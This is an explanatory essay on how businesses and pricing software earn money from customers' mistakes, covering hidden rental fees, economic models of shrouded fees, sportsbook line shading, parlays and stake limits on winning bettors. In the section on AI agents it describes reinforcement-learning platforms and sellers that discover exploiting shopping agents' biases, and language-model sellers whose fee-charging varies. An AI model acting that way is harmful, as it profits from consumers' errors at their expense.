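# AI agents that profit by exploiting their customers instead of informing them

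## Informing customers and exploiting them: the basic distinction

Businesses now use software to set prices, choose who gets a discount and answer customers' questions. This software can earn money from customers who understand the offer or from customers who don't. Suppose a car-rental firm's program reads from a booking that five people are travelling and offers a bigger car for 15 dollars more a day, with the total on the screen. The customer accepts because the bigger car suits her, and a clearer explanation would only make her more certain. Now suppose the program adds a 12-dollar roadside package to the same booking by ticking the box for her, and puts the notice on a page that few people read. She pays because she missed the notice, so a clearer explanation would lose the firm the 12 dollars.

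The legal scholars Bar-Gill and Sunstein make a similar distinction in *Algorithmic Harm* (2025). They expect algorithms to help consumers who are well-informed and have no behavioural biases, but think algorithms can seriously harm those who lack information or have such biases.

To *exploit* a customer is to earn money from her mistake, in a deal that would shrink or vanish if she understood it. To *inform* her is to give her prices or advice that bring her beliefs closer to the truth. A *naive* customer makes a predictable mistake in a given deal, such as overlooking a fee, while a *sophisticated* customer anticipates the mistake and avoids it. These labels apply to a person only within a particular deal, since someone who reads every rental contract may still forget about a gym membership for a year. *Screening out* means refusing, limiting or obstructing customers because they are sophisticated.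 These definitions depend on where the money comes from rather than on intent, so they can be applied to software, where quite possibly nobody meant any harm.

### A rental with a pre-ticked extra

In a hypothetical example, a rental costs the firm 80 dollars. The firm advertises it at 74 dollars and adds a pre-ticked 12-dollar extra that costs nothing to provide. Half the customers notice the extra and cancel it. This simplifies a contract from the simulated rental market in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026). In that contract, the rental also costs the firm 80 dollars, but the advertised rate is near 70, the extra is up to 12 dollars, and the firm adds a refuelling charge.

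| | Pays | Costs the firm | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated customer | 74 | 80 | −6 |
| Naive customer | 86 | 80 | +6 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 0 |

With 100 customers, the firm makes 300 dollars on naive customers and loses 300 on sophisticated ones. If it can recognise and refuse ten of the sophisticated customers, it is 60 dollars better off, and if it can refuse all fifty, it is 300 dollars better off, without offering a better car or supplying it at a lower cost. The customers it refuses would have paid the advertised price for the advertised product and declined only an optional extra.

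Credit cards work in a similar way. Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues (2023) compared cards with and without rewards in *Who Pays For Your Rewards?* and found that sophisticated users profit from reward cards at the expense of naive ones, whatever their income.

Some retailers have been open about wanting fewer of the customers who cost them money. CBS News' *Warding Off 'Demon Customers'* gave examples including shoppers who buy only in big sales and shoppers who claim a rebate and then return the item. It quoted an interview in which Brad Anderson, then chief executive of the electronics chain Best Buy, said, "Those customers, they're smart, and they're costing us money," and explained that the company aimed to make them fewer offers. I would count this as screening out when it is aimed at people who wait for sales, since all they have done is read the prices. A shop can fairly object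 to someone who keeps a rebate on a returned item, because that person has taken money for a purchase that never happened.

### Why competition leaves the fee alone

Rental firms compete on the advertised price, which is what customers compare. If every firm advertised 76 dollars and also charged the extra fee, each would earn an average of 2 dollars per rental, and one of them would try 75. Firms stop cutting at 74, where the average profit is zero. Competition leads them to use the fee income to lower the advertised price, but they still charge the fee.

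An honest rival could charge 80 dollars with no extra. Naive customers compare 80 with 74 and stay away, so the rival runs advertisements that explain the trick. A customer who understands them learns that she can rent the other firm's car for 74 dollars if she cancels the extra. If avoiding the bother of cancelling is worth less than 6 dollars to her, she rents there, cancels, and ends up better off than she would have been at the honest firm.

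The economists Gabaix and Laibson developed this argument in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). In their example, a hotel room costs 100 dollars to supply, Hilton advertises it at 80, and unwary guests pay another 20 for parking, telephone and room service. A guest who knows about the extras can avoid them at an inconvenience worth 10 dollars. Her total is then 90 dollars, so she has no reason to move to a transparent hotel at 100. Telling a customer about the extras therefore helps her but makes her less profitable to every firm, including the one that told her, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing."

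In general terms, let *α* be the share of naive customers, *p̄* the highest fee the firm can collect, and *e* what it costs a sophisticated customer to avoid the fee. Hidden fees can persist when

*α* > *e* / *p̄*.

Under perfect competition a firm with cost *c* then advertises *c* − *αp̄*, which for the rental is 80 − ½ × 12 = 74. The fee stays hidden if the effort of cancelling, *e*, is worth less than 6 dollars, the same 6 dollars as before. If cancelling took 8 dollars' worth of effort, firms would instead show an 8-dollar extra openly and advertise 72, and everybody would pay 80. If it took 2 dollars' worth, sophisticated customers would end up 10 dollars better off than naive ones (76 against 86, counting effort). The only waste to society would be the effort of those who cancel, which averages 1 dollar per customer, and most of the damage would be a transfer from naive customers to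 sophisticated ones.

The result needs several assumptions:

- Some customers ignore the fee entirely when they choose a firm. Customers who were merely unsure of it would assume the worst about any firm that hid its price, and firms would have to disclose.
- Something caps the fee, such as the law or the customer's readiness to walk out.
- Sophisticated customers have a cheap way around it.
- Everybody rents from some firm.
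- The firm cannot tell the two groups apart.

Gabaix and Laibson remark in a footnote that Hilton would like to screen out its sophisticated guests but that this is typically not possible. That was a reasonable assumption about a hotel in 2006, but a firm with a record of each customer's past clicks and cancellations may be able to identify its sophisticated customers and screen them out.

The share of naive customers can also change. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they hold an account, though new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees. In the model in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026), customers try to understand a contract when the loss they would avoid outweighs the effort, so a firm that exploits each customer more has fewer left to exploit. If raising the rental extra from 12 dollars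 to 20 led half of the naive customers to start checking, the firm would collect an average of 5 dollars per rental instead of 6. A monopolist therefore has reason to limit exploitation. Competing firms have less reason to do so, because each must make its offer as attractive as possible to naive customers and ignores the effect on how many remain naive. In this model, competition can therefore deepen exploitation and in some cases leave consumers worse off overall.

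### Customers who misjudge themselves

Unlike the naive renter, who overlooked a term, some customers read every term but mispredict their own later behaviour. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) studies the contracts a firm would write for them. In its example, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay at most 6 dollars. Once she has played, she will want ten more games and will pay up to 5 dollars for each. The casino offers two deals: 6 dollars per game, or the first game free with ten more for 49.99 dollars.

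A visitor who expects to stop after one game takes the deal with a free game, then buys the other ten. A visitor who knows she might keep playing takes the deal that looks more expensive, because at 6 dollars a game she won't be tempted to go on. The casino earns 6 dollars from her and 49.99 from the naive visitor, who has paid for ten games she didn't want when she walked in, even though the casino hid nothing. Eliaz and Spiegler call a contract exploitative when it extracts more than the customer was willing to pay at signing, and they describe it as a kind of bet in which each side believes it is getting the better of the other.

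They assume that a single seller correctly forecasts how customers' tastes will change between signing a contract and acting under it, while customers underestimate the change to different degrees. The seller cannot see how naive each customer is, but can offer and enforce any contract. A reader who thinks the visitor's later wish to gamble is as much hers as the earlier one will not accept that she lost anything, and this disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

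The best menu in this model turns nobody away, as long as there is some profit in serving sophisticated customers, who know themselves. Economists call this "screening", meaning that customers sort themselves by what they choose, rather than that the firm excludes some of them. The casino has no reason to refuse sophisticated visitors, because it makes money on them. A firm gains by refusing sophisticated customers only if it loses money on them, as the rental firm does because they collect a discount that naive customers pay for.

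### When the firm knows who is naive

In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) ask what happens when a firm has outside information about who is likely to make the mistake. Suppose half of a monopoly bank's customers overdraw more than the others, perhaps because they value the convenience. A bank that can identify these customers will charge them more for the account itself and drop the overdraft fee to zero, since the fee only discourages overdrafts they would gladly pay for through the higher account charge. Total welfare does not fall, and it often rises.

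The extra overdrafts may, though, be slips, such as badly timed bills. Customers who don't expect to slip won't pay more for the account, so the bank can profit from their slips only through the overdraft fee. In the paper's stylised example, a bank that cannot tell its customers apart charges everyone 1 dollar per dollar overdrawn. A bank that can tell them apart charges naive customers 2 dollars and sophisticated customers nothing. Each naive customer's loss then rises from 2 dollars to 4, the bank's profit per customer rises from 5.50 to 6, and total welfare falls from 4.50 to 4. Competition between banks would lower the monthly charge but not the overdraft fee, because customers don't consider costs they don't expect when they choose a bank.

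The model assumes that firms predict behaviour correctly and that naive and sophisticated customers hold the same beliefs when they sign up, so no menu of contracts could separate them. The welfare result also depends on where the waste arises. In the rental example, the waste is the effort of cancelling the extra. A firm that knew exactly whom to charge would remove this waste by not adding the extra for sophisticated customers. Total welfare would then be at its highest even though naive customers still paid a fee they had not noticed, so total welfare is a poor measure of exploitation.

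It is also unclear who would lose if every rental firm could tell naive customers from sophisticated ones. Competition would push the advertised price for naive customers down to 68 dollars, so they would pay 80 with the 12-dollar extra. Sophisticated customers would pay 80 with no extra. Naive customers would be 6 dollars better off than before, provided the extra stayed at 12. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that the net effect can be positive or negative, because firms also tend to raise the hidden charge on people they know to be naive. If only one firm could tell its customers apart, it would keep the 6 dollars.

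In 2017 they called the direct evidence for such sorting limited. They cited one study of lenders that aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated populations, and another of credit card companies that offered less educated borrowers low introductory rates with high late fees.

### Adverse selection

A firm may also have an honest reason to avoid customers who know a lot. *Adverse selection* is the loss a seller suffers when those who accept its offer know more than it does. It matters most to a *market maker*, a firm or program that quotes prices and trades with anyone who accepts them. Suppose a market maker believes a share is worth 100 dollars and offers to buy at 99 and sell at 101. Nine in ten customers trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as raising cash or investing a salary, and the market maker earns 1 dollar from each. The tenth has learned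 that the share is worth 110 and buys at 101, which costs the market maker 9 dollars. The market maker breaks even across the ten trades, and it too would gain by turning the tenth customer away.

The market maker's accounts look just like the rental firm's, but its profitable customers pay for a different reason. The nine give up a dollar to trade at once, and most would still do so if they understood the whole arrangement. If every renter understood the rental, the fee income would disappear, and so would the discount on which the firm was losing money. By contrast, the market maker would still lose money to the informed trader even if nobody in the market ever made a mistake. So a firm's losses on its best-informed customers don't show that it exploits the others. That depends on whether the others would still take the deal if they understood it. In practice, a firm may lose money on its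 best-informed customers for both reasons.

### Lying, high prices and price discrimination

A seller can exploit customers without saying anything false. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used payment-card records to show that cancellations were much higher in months when a customer's card was replaced and subscriptions needed active renewal. It estimates that the obstacles to cancelling, whether inattention or effort, roughly double sellers' revenue on average. This is a hard case because subscribers who have forgotten the charge are making a mistake, while those who know about it and can't be bothered to cancel are not. Even then, a seller who deliberately made cancelling tedious bears some blame.

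A high price is not exploitation either, if the buyer knows it, but it can be hard to tell from outside whether the buyer does. Gabaix and Laibson calculate that printing ten pages a day at 10 cents a page costs $1,460 over four years, on a printer that might sell for $50. They cite a finding that only 3 percent of owners claimed to know the printing cost when they bought. A buyer who has worked out the cost and one who hasn't can buy the same printer and ink at the same prices. The sign to look for is that most buyers guess too low, since a buyer who doesn't know the cost might also guess too high.

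Ordinary price discrimination charges people according to what the product is worth to them, as a cinema does when it gives students a discount. The overdraft customers are harder to classify, because the bank's records look the same whether people value overdrafts or overdraw by mistake. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest looking at what banks advertise. Customers who knew they would overdraw often would welcome a package with cheap overdrafts and a higher monthly charge, so if banks never advertise one, mistakes are the more likely explanation. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill similarly treats charging a customer more for overestimating a product as more harmful than charging a customer more for being richer or liking it more.

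### What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent, defined broadly to cover these cases, is a program that chooses prices, offers or messages for customers, or buys things for them, without a person approving each choice. Such programs differ in how much of their behavior people specified and how much the program learned.

A scoring model leaves most of the decisions with people. It estimates something about each customer, such as the profit she will bring, and a rule sends an offer to everyone who scores above a threshold. Staff choose what to estimate, what to offer and where to set the threshold, and the model learns only who scores high. But a rental firm that scored its customers by profit would still rank naive customers (+6) above sophisticated ones (−6), even if no one had mentioned naivety.

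People who use a learning pricing program set the goal and perhaps a range of permitted prices, and the program finds out by trial what is profitable. It can therefore arrive at a method that nobody chose. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a market in which a platform ranks products and sellers write the listings. The platform and the sellers each use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Each discovers independently that it is profitable to exploit the biases of the AI agents that shop for consumers, and the consumers are harmed by their agents' mistakes.

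A language model used to buy or sell is instructed in ordinary language and has tendencies from its training, which another company usually carried out. In one test, Huang and Xiao kept the simulated renters, their assistants and the random draws the same and changed only the language model that played the sellers. The new sellers charged no fees in 87 percent of seller-periods (one seller in one round), compared with about a fifth for the original sellers. A firm choosing between these two models would be setting much of its fee policy, perhaps without knowing it.

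## Sportsbook odds set against bettors' mistakes

A sportsbook is a company that takes bets on sport. Its standard bet on American football uses a *point spread*, a handicap that makes an uneven game a roughly even bet. If the Chiefs are 3-point favourites, a bet on them wins only if they win by more than 3 points, which bettors call covering the spread. A bet on the underdog wins if the underdog wins the game or loses by fewer than 3 points. If the Chiefs win by exactly 3, everyone gets their stake back.

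The bookmaker earns its margin, known as the "vig", by paying winners less than even money. A bettor usually risks 110 dollars to win 100. If two people each bet 110 dollars on opposite teams, the bookmaker takes in 220 dollars, pays the winner 210 and keeps 10, or 4.5 percent of the stakes, whichever team covers the spread.

Whelan (2026), in *The Book Balancing Myth*, calls the textbook view of bookmakers completely wrong. In that view, bookmakers always try to move the spread until the money on the two sides is equal, then collect the margin without risk. A bookmaker like that needs to know what bettors will do but needs no opinion about football, and it gains nothing from bettors' mistakes about the teams. Whelan traces the idea from a 1967 academic paper to Wikipedia and Google's AI summaries.

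### Levitt's argument

The economist Steven Levitt made the best-known case against the textbook view in a working paper, *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), and then in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004). He argued that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do and know which teams bettors like to back. If bettors like favourites, a bookmaker can "shade the line" by setting the spread a little too high, so that favourites cover less than half the time but still attract most of the money.

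Let *f* be the share of the money on the favourite and *p* the chance that the favourite covers. The share of all money that loses is then

½ + 2(*f* − ½)(½ − *p*).

If the money is evenly split or the spread is fair, the second term is zero and the bookmaker expects the usual 4.5 percent. It expects more only when most of the money is on the side that is less likely to cover. Suppose the bookmaker raises the spread until the favourite covers 48 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the money stays on the favourite. Out of every 100 dollars staked, the bookmaker then keeps an average of 50.40 dollars from losing bets and pays 45.09 dollars in winnings on the other 49.60. That leaves 5.31 dollars, about a sixth more than usual.

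People who back the favourite pay for nearly all of this. They lose an average of 8.4 cents per dollar, compared with 0.7 cents for people who back the underdog. A pricing program told only to maximise expected profit would also shade the line if it had learned how bettors respond to the spread.

### What the contest data showed

Researchers before Levitt could see the spreads but rarely the bets. He obtained 19,770 picks on 242 games from a contest that an online sportsbook ran during the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread, and most of the prize money went to the entrant with the most correct picks.

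In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks fell on one side. Favourites drew 60.6 percent of picks overall and 68.2 percent when they played away from home. A bookmaker that wanted a balanced book could easily have corrected for something as visible as which team was playing at home.

The popular bets also did worse. Picks on visiting favourites won 47.8 percent of the time and picks on home underdogs won 57.7 percent. One season is a small sample, so Levitt also checked 4,793 games from 1980 to 2001. Favourites beat the spread in 48.2 percent of those games, and visiting favourites beat it 46.7 percent of the time.

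Levitt calculated from the contest figures that bettors should win 49.45 percent of their bets, which would raise the bookmaker's gross profit by 23 percent, from 4.5 percent of stakes to 5.6 percent. This expected figure assumes that bettors have no skill at choosing which favourites to back. The contestants won 50.1 percent of their picks, which at ordinary odds would have left the bookmaker with about 4.4 percent of stakes, slightly less than a balanced book would earn. Levitt could not tell statistically whether the difference was due to skill or luck.

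The extra risk is small for a bookmaker that takes bets all season. Levitt estimated that a bookmaker with 63 percent of the money on teams that cover the spread 48 percent of the time would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

### The 52.4 percent limit

Bettors who don't share the bias limit how far a bookmaker can shade the line. A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 and wins a share *w* of her bets breaks even when 100*w* = 110(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 52.4 percent. If favourites cover 48 percent of the time, someone who always backs underdogs wins 52 percent of her bets and loses a little. If the bookmaker shades the line until favourites cover only 47 percent of the time, she wins 53 percent and earns 1.2 cents per dollar bet without knowing anything about football, and others would copy her.

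With 60 percent of the money on favourites, a bookmaker that shades its odds up to this limit earns 5.5 percent of stakes, so shading adds at most about one cent per dollar staked. Levitt concluded that bookmakers had shaded their odds about as far as they could. They had gone slightly too far with visiting favourites, since betting against every one of them for 21 seasons would have made a small profit. A bookmaker can safely shade further only if it can refuse or limit customers who take the other side.

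### Later tests

Paul and Weinbach (2007) pointed out in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?* that Levitt's contestants paid one fee for the season and lost no further money on a wrong pick, which makes them an odd group to generalise from. They collected the actual shares of money bet at a large online sportsbook in the 2006 NFL season and found the same pattern. They estimated that about 61 percent of the money went on a home team favoured by 7 points, and 77 percent on a visiting team favoured by 7.

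In the 103 games where at least 70 percent of the money was on the favourite, the underdog covered 64 percent of the time. That supports Levitt on the direction of the bias. But 64 percent is far above the 52.4 percent limit, and no bookmaker would choose to offer bets that good, so much of the excess was probably luck. Paul and Weinbach themselves note that backing home underdogs a year earlier would have lost a lot of money.

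Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, used four NFL seasons of data from four online sportsbooks. In about nine games out of ten, the bets were so lopsided that the bookmaker would not have profited if the more heavily backed side won. Yet the spreads were, with one possible exception in 2006, unbiased forecasts of the results. Humphreys simulated the bookmakers' profits on a scale where a balanced book earns 5. With opening spreads, the simulated profits for the four seasons were 4.7, 8.4, 4.2 and 6.2. The average is a little above 5, but the profits varied too much for four seasons to show whether the bookmakers gained from shading the spreads or were lucky.

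Levitt's theory fits basketball less well. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (2008), Paul and Weinbach studied 3,625 professional games. Favourites drew 58 percent of the bets, and visiting favourites drew considerably more than home ones. But underdogs covered the spread only 50.7 percent of the time, and visiting favourites covered it slightly more than half the time. Bettors had much the same bias as in football, but bookmakers seem to have made little use of it.

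Paul and Weinbach's *Sportsbook Behavior in the NCAA Football Betting Market* (2009) found signs of shading in college football where the bias was clearest, such as games with visiting favourites, and fair lines elsewhere. Their *Revisiting the Balanced Book Hypothesis* (2021) found that underdogs again did better than they should have in the 2020 NFL season. Bets on the total number of points split evenly, even though bettors preferred high totals in some games.

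Whelan describes a similar result for soccer, from a 2016 study by Flepp, Nüesch and Franck. About 80 percent of the money at a German bookmaker was bet on matches to have more than 2.5 goals, presumably because it is dull to watch a match hoping nobody scores. The bookmaker did not adjust its odds to exploit this, and bets on more or fewer than 2.5 goals returned the same on average.

None of these studies found balanced books, and bookmakers' results have also swung more than they would have with balanced books. Fortune (2025) reported that 26 NFL upsets in September 2024 helped Nevada sportsbooks make a record 80.9 million dollars, but favourites then won most of the remaining games and bettors did unusually well.

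The remaining dispute is about shading. A bookmaker that sets fair odds and accepts lopsided betting still earns its 4.5 percent on average, so a lopsided book does not by itself show that anyone is exploiting a bias. In *The Balanced Book Myth*, Whelan doubts that shading matters much. He argues that the sportsbook DraftKings would not publish how the money is split on each bet, as it now does, if this helped customers win. This is good evidence against shading beyond the 52.4 percent limit, but weaker evidence against shading within it, where a customer who used the figures to bet against the crowd would still lose. Modest shading seems likely in NFL spreads, but there is little sign of it in several other markets.

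Some bookmakers have also adjusted the odds for individual customers. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* studied the records of illegal New York operations and found that the larger ones set prices according to a customer's betting history. Levitt cites Strumpf's finding that bookmakers gave substantially worse odds to customers they knew always bet on the Yankees, the local baseball team. This avoids the problem of the 52.4 percent limit, because the bookmaker doesn't offer anyone else the matching good odds on the other team.

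Whether bookmakers are exploiting bettors also depends partly on why people back favourites. A post on the research blog Data Colada attributes the preference to a mistake, which is that people ignore the spread when they form a first impression of which team to bet on. Levitt more cautiously noted that some people may enjoy betting on the better team. If they know this costs them a few cents more, the bookmaker is charging for something they like rather than exploiting them.

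### What bettors expect to lose

Shading adds at most about a cent per dollar. Bettors can make a bigger mistake by overlooking the margin altogether. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) measured this in a field experiment at Stanford, reported in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* They advertised on social media for people who bet at least weekly and had staked at least 100 dollars in the past month. Participants linked their sportsbook accounts, so the researchers could see their bets instead of relying on memory. The final sample was 444 people, and the median participant staked 153 dollars a week.

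In three surveys over two months in 2024, participants estimated how much they would gain or lose per $100 staked over the next thirty days. On average they expected to break even, but they lost $7.50 per $100. Luck has a large effect on two months of results, but this loss is about what one would expect, since the average American sportsbook kept 9 percent of stakes in 2023.

Participants varied widely around the average. The researchers estimate that 9 percent were too pessimistic about their returns, while 10 percent overestimated them by more than 20 cents per dollar. Participants were better educated than weekly sports bettors in general and scored higher on a test of gambling knowledge, so the typical error may be larger among other bettors. But only a minority of eligible people agreed to share their accounts, and they may differ from the rest in ways the surveys did not capture.

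Participants seem to have known that they had lost and expected to do better anyway. They did not overstate their winnings when they answered similar questions about the past, and paying them for accurate predictions did not change their answers, so they were probably not boasting or misunderstanding the question. Showing a random half of them their actual past results, as some sportsbooks now do, did not make their predictions more realistic, perhaps because they already knew they had lost.

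### Parlays

A *parlay* combines several bets, called legs, and pays only if all of them win. Brown and colleagues found that people who put a large share of their money on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who put little on them. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for parlays' longer odds, which suggests that the multiple legs themselves confuse bettors.

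The arithmetic shows how the margin can escape notice. Take independent legs, each with an even chance of winning and each at the standard price. A single bet returns 95.5 cents per dollar on average. In a parlay that figure multiplies by itself once for each leg:

| Legs | Chance of winning | Payout on a 10-dollar bet | Fair payout | Average loss per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $19.09 | $20 | 4.5 cents |
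| 2 | 1 in 4 | $36.45 | $40 | 8.9 cents |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | $132.83 | $160 | 17.0 cents |

The app shows the bettor a payout of $132.83 on a $10 bet, but not her chance of winning or the fair payout of $160. To find the sportsbook's margin, she has to work out the fair payout herself. This is harder when the legs come from the same game, because she can't just multiply their separate chances. For example, if a quarterback throws three interceptions, the other team is more likely to win. Unlike the sportsbook, she probably doesn't have a model that accounts for this.

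Brown and colleagues cite anecdotal figures of 20 to 30 percent for sportsbooks' margins on parlays. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief on the same research, says that in the few states that report parlays separately, they bring in 60 to 75 percent of revenue from only 25 to 35 percent of the money staked. At the midpoints of those ranges, sportsbooks earn nearly five times as much per dollar staked on parlays as on other bets.

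### Paying for entertainment

The industry replies that people bet for fun and that their losses are the price of the entertainment. David Forman of the American Gaming Association, whom Brown and colleagues quote in their slides, said of sports betting, "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option."

In the Stanford study, 81 percent of participants said that betting made watching sport more fun, and only 39 percent gave winning money on average as a reason to bet. At the average rate of loss, a participant with median stakes would lose about 11 dollars a week, which is not much for a hobby. Brown and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people buy lottery tickets without overestimating what they will get back, so gambling does not depend on this mistake.

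But cinema-goers know the ticket price, while the average participant in this study thought the entertainment was free. More than a quarter of participants bet over 1,000 dollars a week, which at the same rate costs at least 75 dollars. Some would happily pay that, but people who enjoy betting might not bet as much if they knew the true price.

Participants in the study predicted that they would bet roughly a sixth less if they learned that they were 2 percent worse at making money from betting than they had thought. The real gap was 7.5 cents per dollar, so a full correction would probably reduce betting by considerably more, though participants were answering a hypothetical question. By the definition used for the rental firm, the income sportsbooks would lose after a full correction comes from exploiting customers, while the rest comes from people who would pay for the fun anyway.

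*Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets*, an experiment in Brazil by Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, found that bettors expected to get back about 1.75 reais for each real staked, when the regulatory benchmark was 0.85. Giving them information lowered their estimates by 28 to 37 percent, but reduced the share of a windfall they put into betting by only 2.1 percentage points. This result favours the industry less than it first seems to, because even a 37 percent cut from 1.75 leaves an expected return of about 1.10, so on average the bettors still expected to make money.

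## Sportsbook stake limits that keep out winning bettors

A bookmaker can leave beatable odds on its website and limit how much the people who beat them may bet. It does this with a *stake factor*, the multiple of the standard maximum bet that a customer may place. If the standard maximum on a game is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.02 can bet $20, and one with a stake factor of 5 can bet $5,000. In Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*, Andrew Steffen, a compliance manager at the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, gave a similar example of a limited customer who tries to bet $1,000 and immediately hears from the sportsbook that she can bet only $20.

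Stake limits also let a bookmaker shade its odds beyond the 52.4 percent threshold without losing much to people who bet against the crowd.

### How a sportsbook profiles an account

Sportsbooks don't publish their methods, but regulators' questions and the explanations that sportsbooks send to limited customers suggest roughly this sequence:

1. A new account starts with the standard limits, which means a stake factor of 1.
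2. The sportsbook compares the odds the customer got on each bet with the final odds before the event.
3. It looks for patterns it dislikes. The notices reviewed in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* mention coordinated betting, bets on live games before the odds have caught up with play, and arbitrage, which means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers to lock in a profit.
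4. Staff or software raises or lowers the stake factor, sometimes for one sport only.
5. The sportsbook applies the new limit to later bets, and it may eventually close the account.

The comparison in the second step gives the customer's *closing line value*, which is how much better her odds were than the final ones. Decimal odds give the total payout per dollar staked, so odds of 2.10 return 2.10 dollars on a winning one-dollar bet. If she bets at 2.10 and the odds close at 1.95, she has beaten the close by

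2.10 / 1.95 − 1 = 7.7 percent.

If 1.95 were a fair price, her bet at 2.10 would make an average profit of 7.7 cents per dollar. But closing odds usually include the bookmaker's margin. If the other side also closed at 1.95, each side had about an even chance, and her average profit was 2.10 × 0.5 − 1, or 5 cents per dollar.

A sportsbook needs many bets to identify a skilled customer from her winnings, because luck affects them so much. A customer who makes 100 equal bets like this one still has a nearly one in three chance of losing money overall. Her closing line value is much less noisy, so the sportsbook can use it to identify her sooner, possibly while she is still losing money.

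### A strategy that worked until bookmakers limited it

Closing line value is useful only if closing odds are accurate. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) compared the closing odds on 479,440 soccer games with the results. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and found that the average almost perfectly predicted how often each result occurred, after a fixed deduction for the bookmakers' margin.

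They then used that average to bet. Their program ignored the teams and looked for any bookmaker whose odds were well above everyone else's. If *p* is one divided by the average odds, the program recommended a bet when the best available odds exceeded

1 / (*p* − 0.05).

With average odds of 2.00, for example, *p* is 0.5 and the program would bet with any bookmaker offering more than 2.22.

In simulated bets on ten years of closing odds, this strategy returned 3.5 percent, while randomly chosen bets at the best available odds lost 3.3 percent. The researchers then placed 265 bets of $50 each in real money over five months in 2016 and made $957.50. That is too few bets to prove much. Even with 407 practice bets added, a random bettor would have done as well about one time in eleven. The case for the strategy rests mainly on the simulations, which may be somewhat optimistic because about 30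 percent of the odds on the researchers' dashboard had already changed when they checked the bookmakers' sites.

Within months, bookmakers began refusing the researchers' bets, holding them for manual inspection or accepting only stakes under $50. Sportingbet capped one bet at $1.25. The researchers gave up and compared the practice to bait advertising, in which a shop advertises goods it doesn't intend to sell on the advertised terms.

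The comparison is partly fair, since the bookmakers advertised those odds to the public. But the program made its money by finding odds that were out of line with the rest of the market, so the bookmakers' losses to it were adverse selection.

### What the Massachusetts data showed

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission investigated whether the state's licensed sportsbooks set betting limits according to customers' skill. In December 2024 it asked all of them for the stake factor, closing line value and VIP status of each customer whose stake factor was above or below 1. VIPs have a personal host at the sportsbook who can offer them incentives to keep betting. In June 2025 the commission asked for the same information about the same accounts to see whether stake factors had changed with customers' performance.

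A staff memo attached to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reported that customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have had their limits lowered, and customers who didn't were more likely to have had them raised. Very few customers with lowered limits were VIPs, while those with raised limits were far more likely to be.

Sportsbooks had limited 0.64 percent of accounts. Of those, about 70 percent could bet less than a quarter of the standard maximum, and 12.7 percent could bet less than a hundredth of it.

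Most stake factors stayed the same over the six months, even when the customer's closing line value had changed substantially. A customer who looked skilled during a good run may therefore remain limited after it ends. The unchanged factors also suggest that sportsbooks don't continuously adjust most limits to match the risk. One might expect them to do so if they used limits purely to control risk.

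Staff published the direction of these relationships but not their strength, and noted that other variables probably affect stake factors too. The memo therefore can't show what proportion of skilled bettors a sportsbook limits.

### What the British data showed

In early 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission collected a larger set of data, covering most of the online market in 2024. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, by the commission's chief executive, Rhodes (2025), reports that operators had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31 percent. They had lowered the stake factors of 2.68 percent of accounts and closed 2.23 percent for commercial reasons, with many accounts in both groups. More than half of the customers with lowered stake factors could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

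The British rate is almost seven times the Massachusetts rate, but the two regulators counted differently. The British regulator counted only active accounts and included closures. The Massachusetts regulator asked for stake factors and the number of registered customers, which may include many people who had stopped betting. Neither figure is the share of people affected, because one person can have accounts with several bookmakers.

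In Britain, 46.78 percent of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42 percent of all active accounts. These percentages imply that operators restricted about 8 percent of winning accounts and 3 percent of losing ones. They left most winning accounts unrestricted, probably because many had made only a few lucky bets.

Slightly more than half of the restricted accounts had lost money overall. Some may have belonged to skilled bettors whom the bookmaker spotted before their luck evened out, and others to people it misjudged or restricted for another reason. The figures don't separate these groups.

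### The operators' defence

In CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*, executives from five large sportsbooks said that limits affect no more than 1 percent of bettors. This isn't very reassuring, because few bettors consistently beat the closing odds, and that 1 percent could include most of them. FanDuel's figure in Edelstein (2025), *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone*, is even less informative. The company said that only 0.043 percent of wagers were at the maximum limit, but a bettor who quits when her limit falls to a few dollars places no more wagers to count.

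The executives' better argument was about *courtsiding*, in which someone at a game uses what they have just seen to bet before the sportsbook can adjust its odds. Sportsbooks also make mistakes. *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025) describes a case in which a DraftKings employee wrongly marked a baseball player as not taking part. This let a customer combine related bets at far too generous odds and turn stakes of $12,950 into a payout of $934,147.83. DraftKings asked to void some of the bets, and Massachusetts refused.

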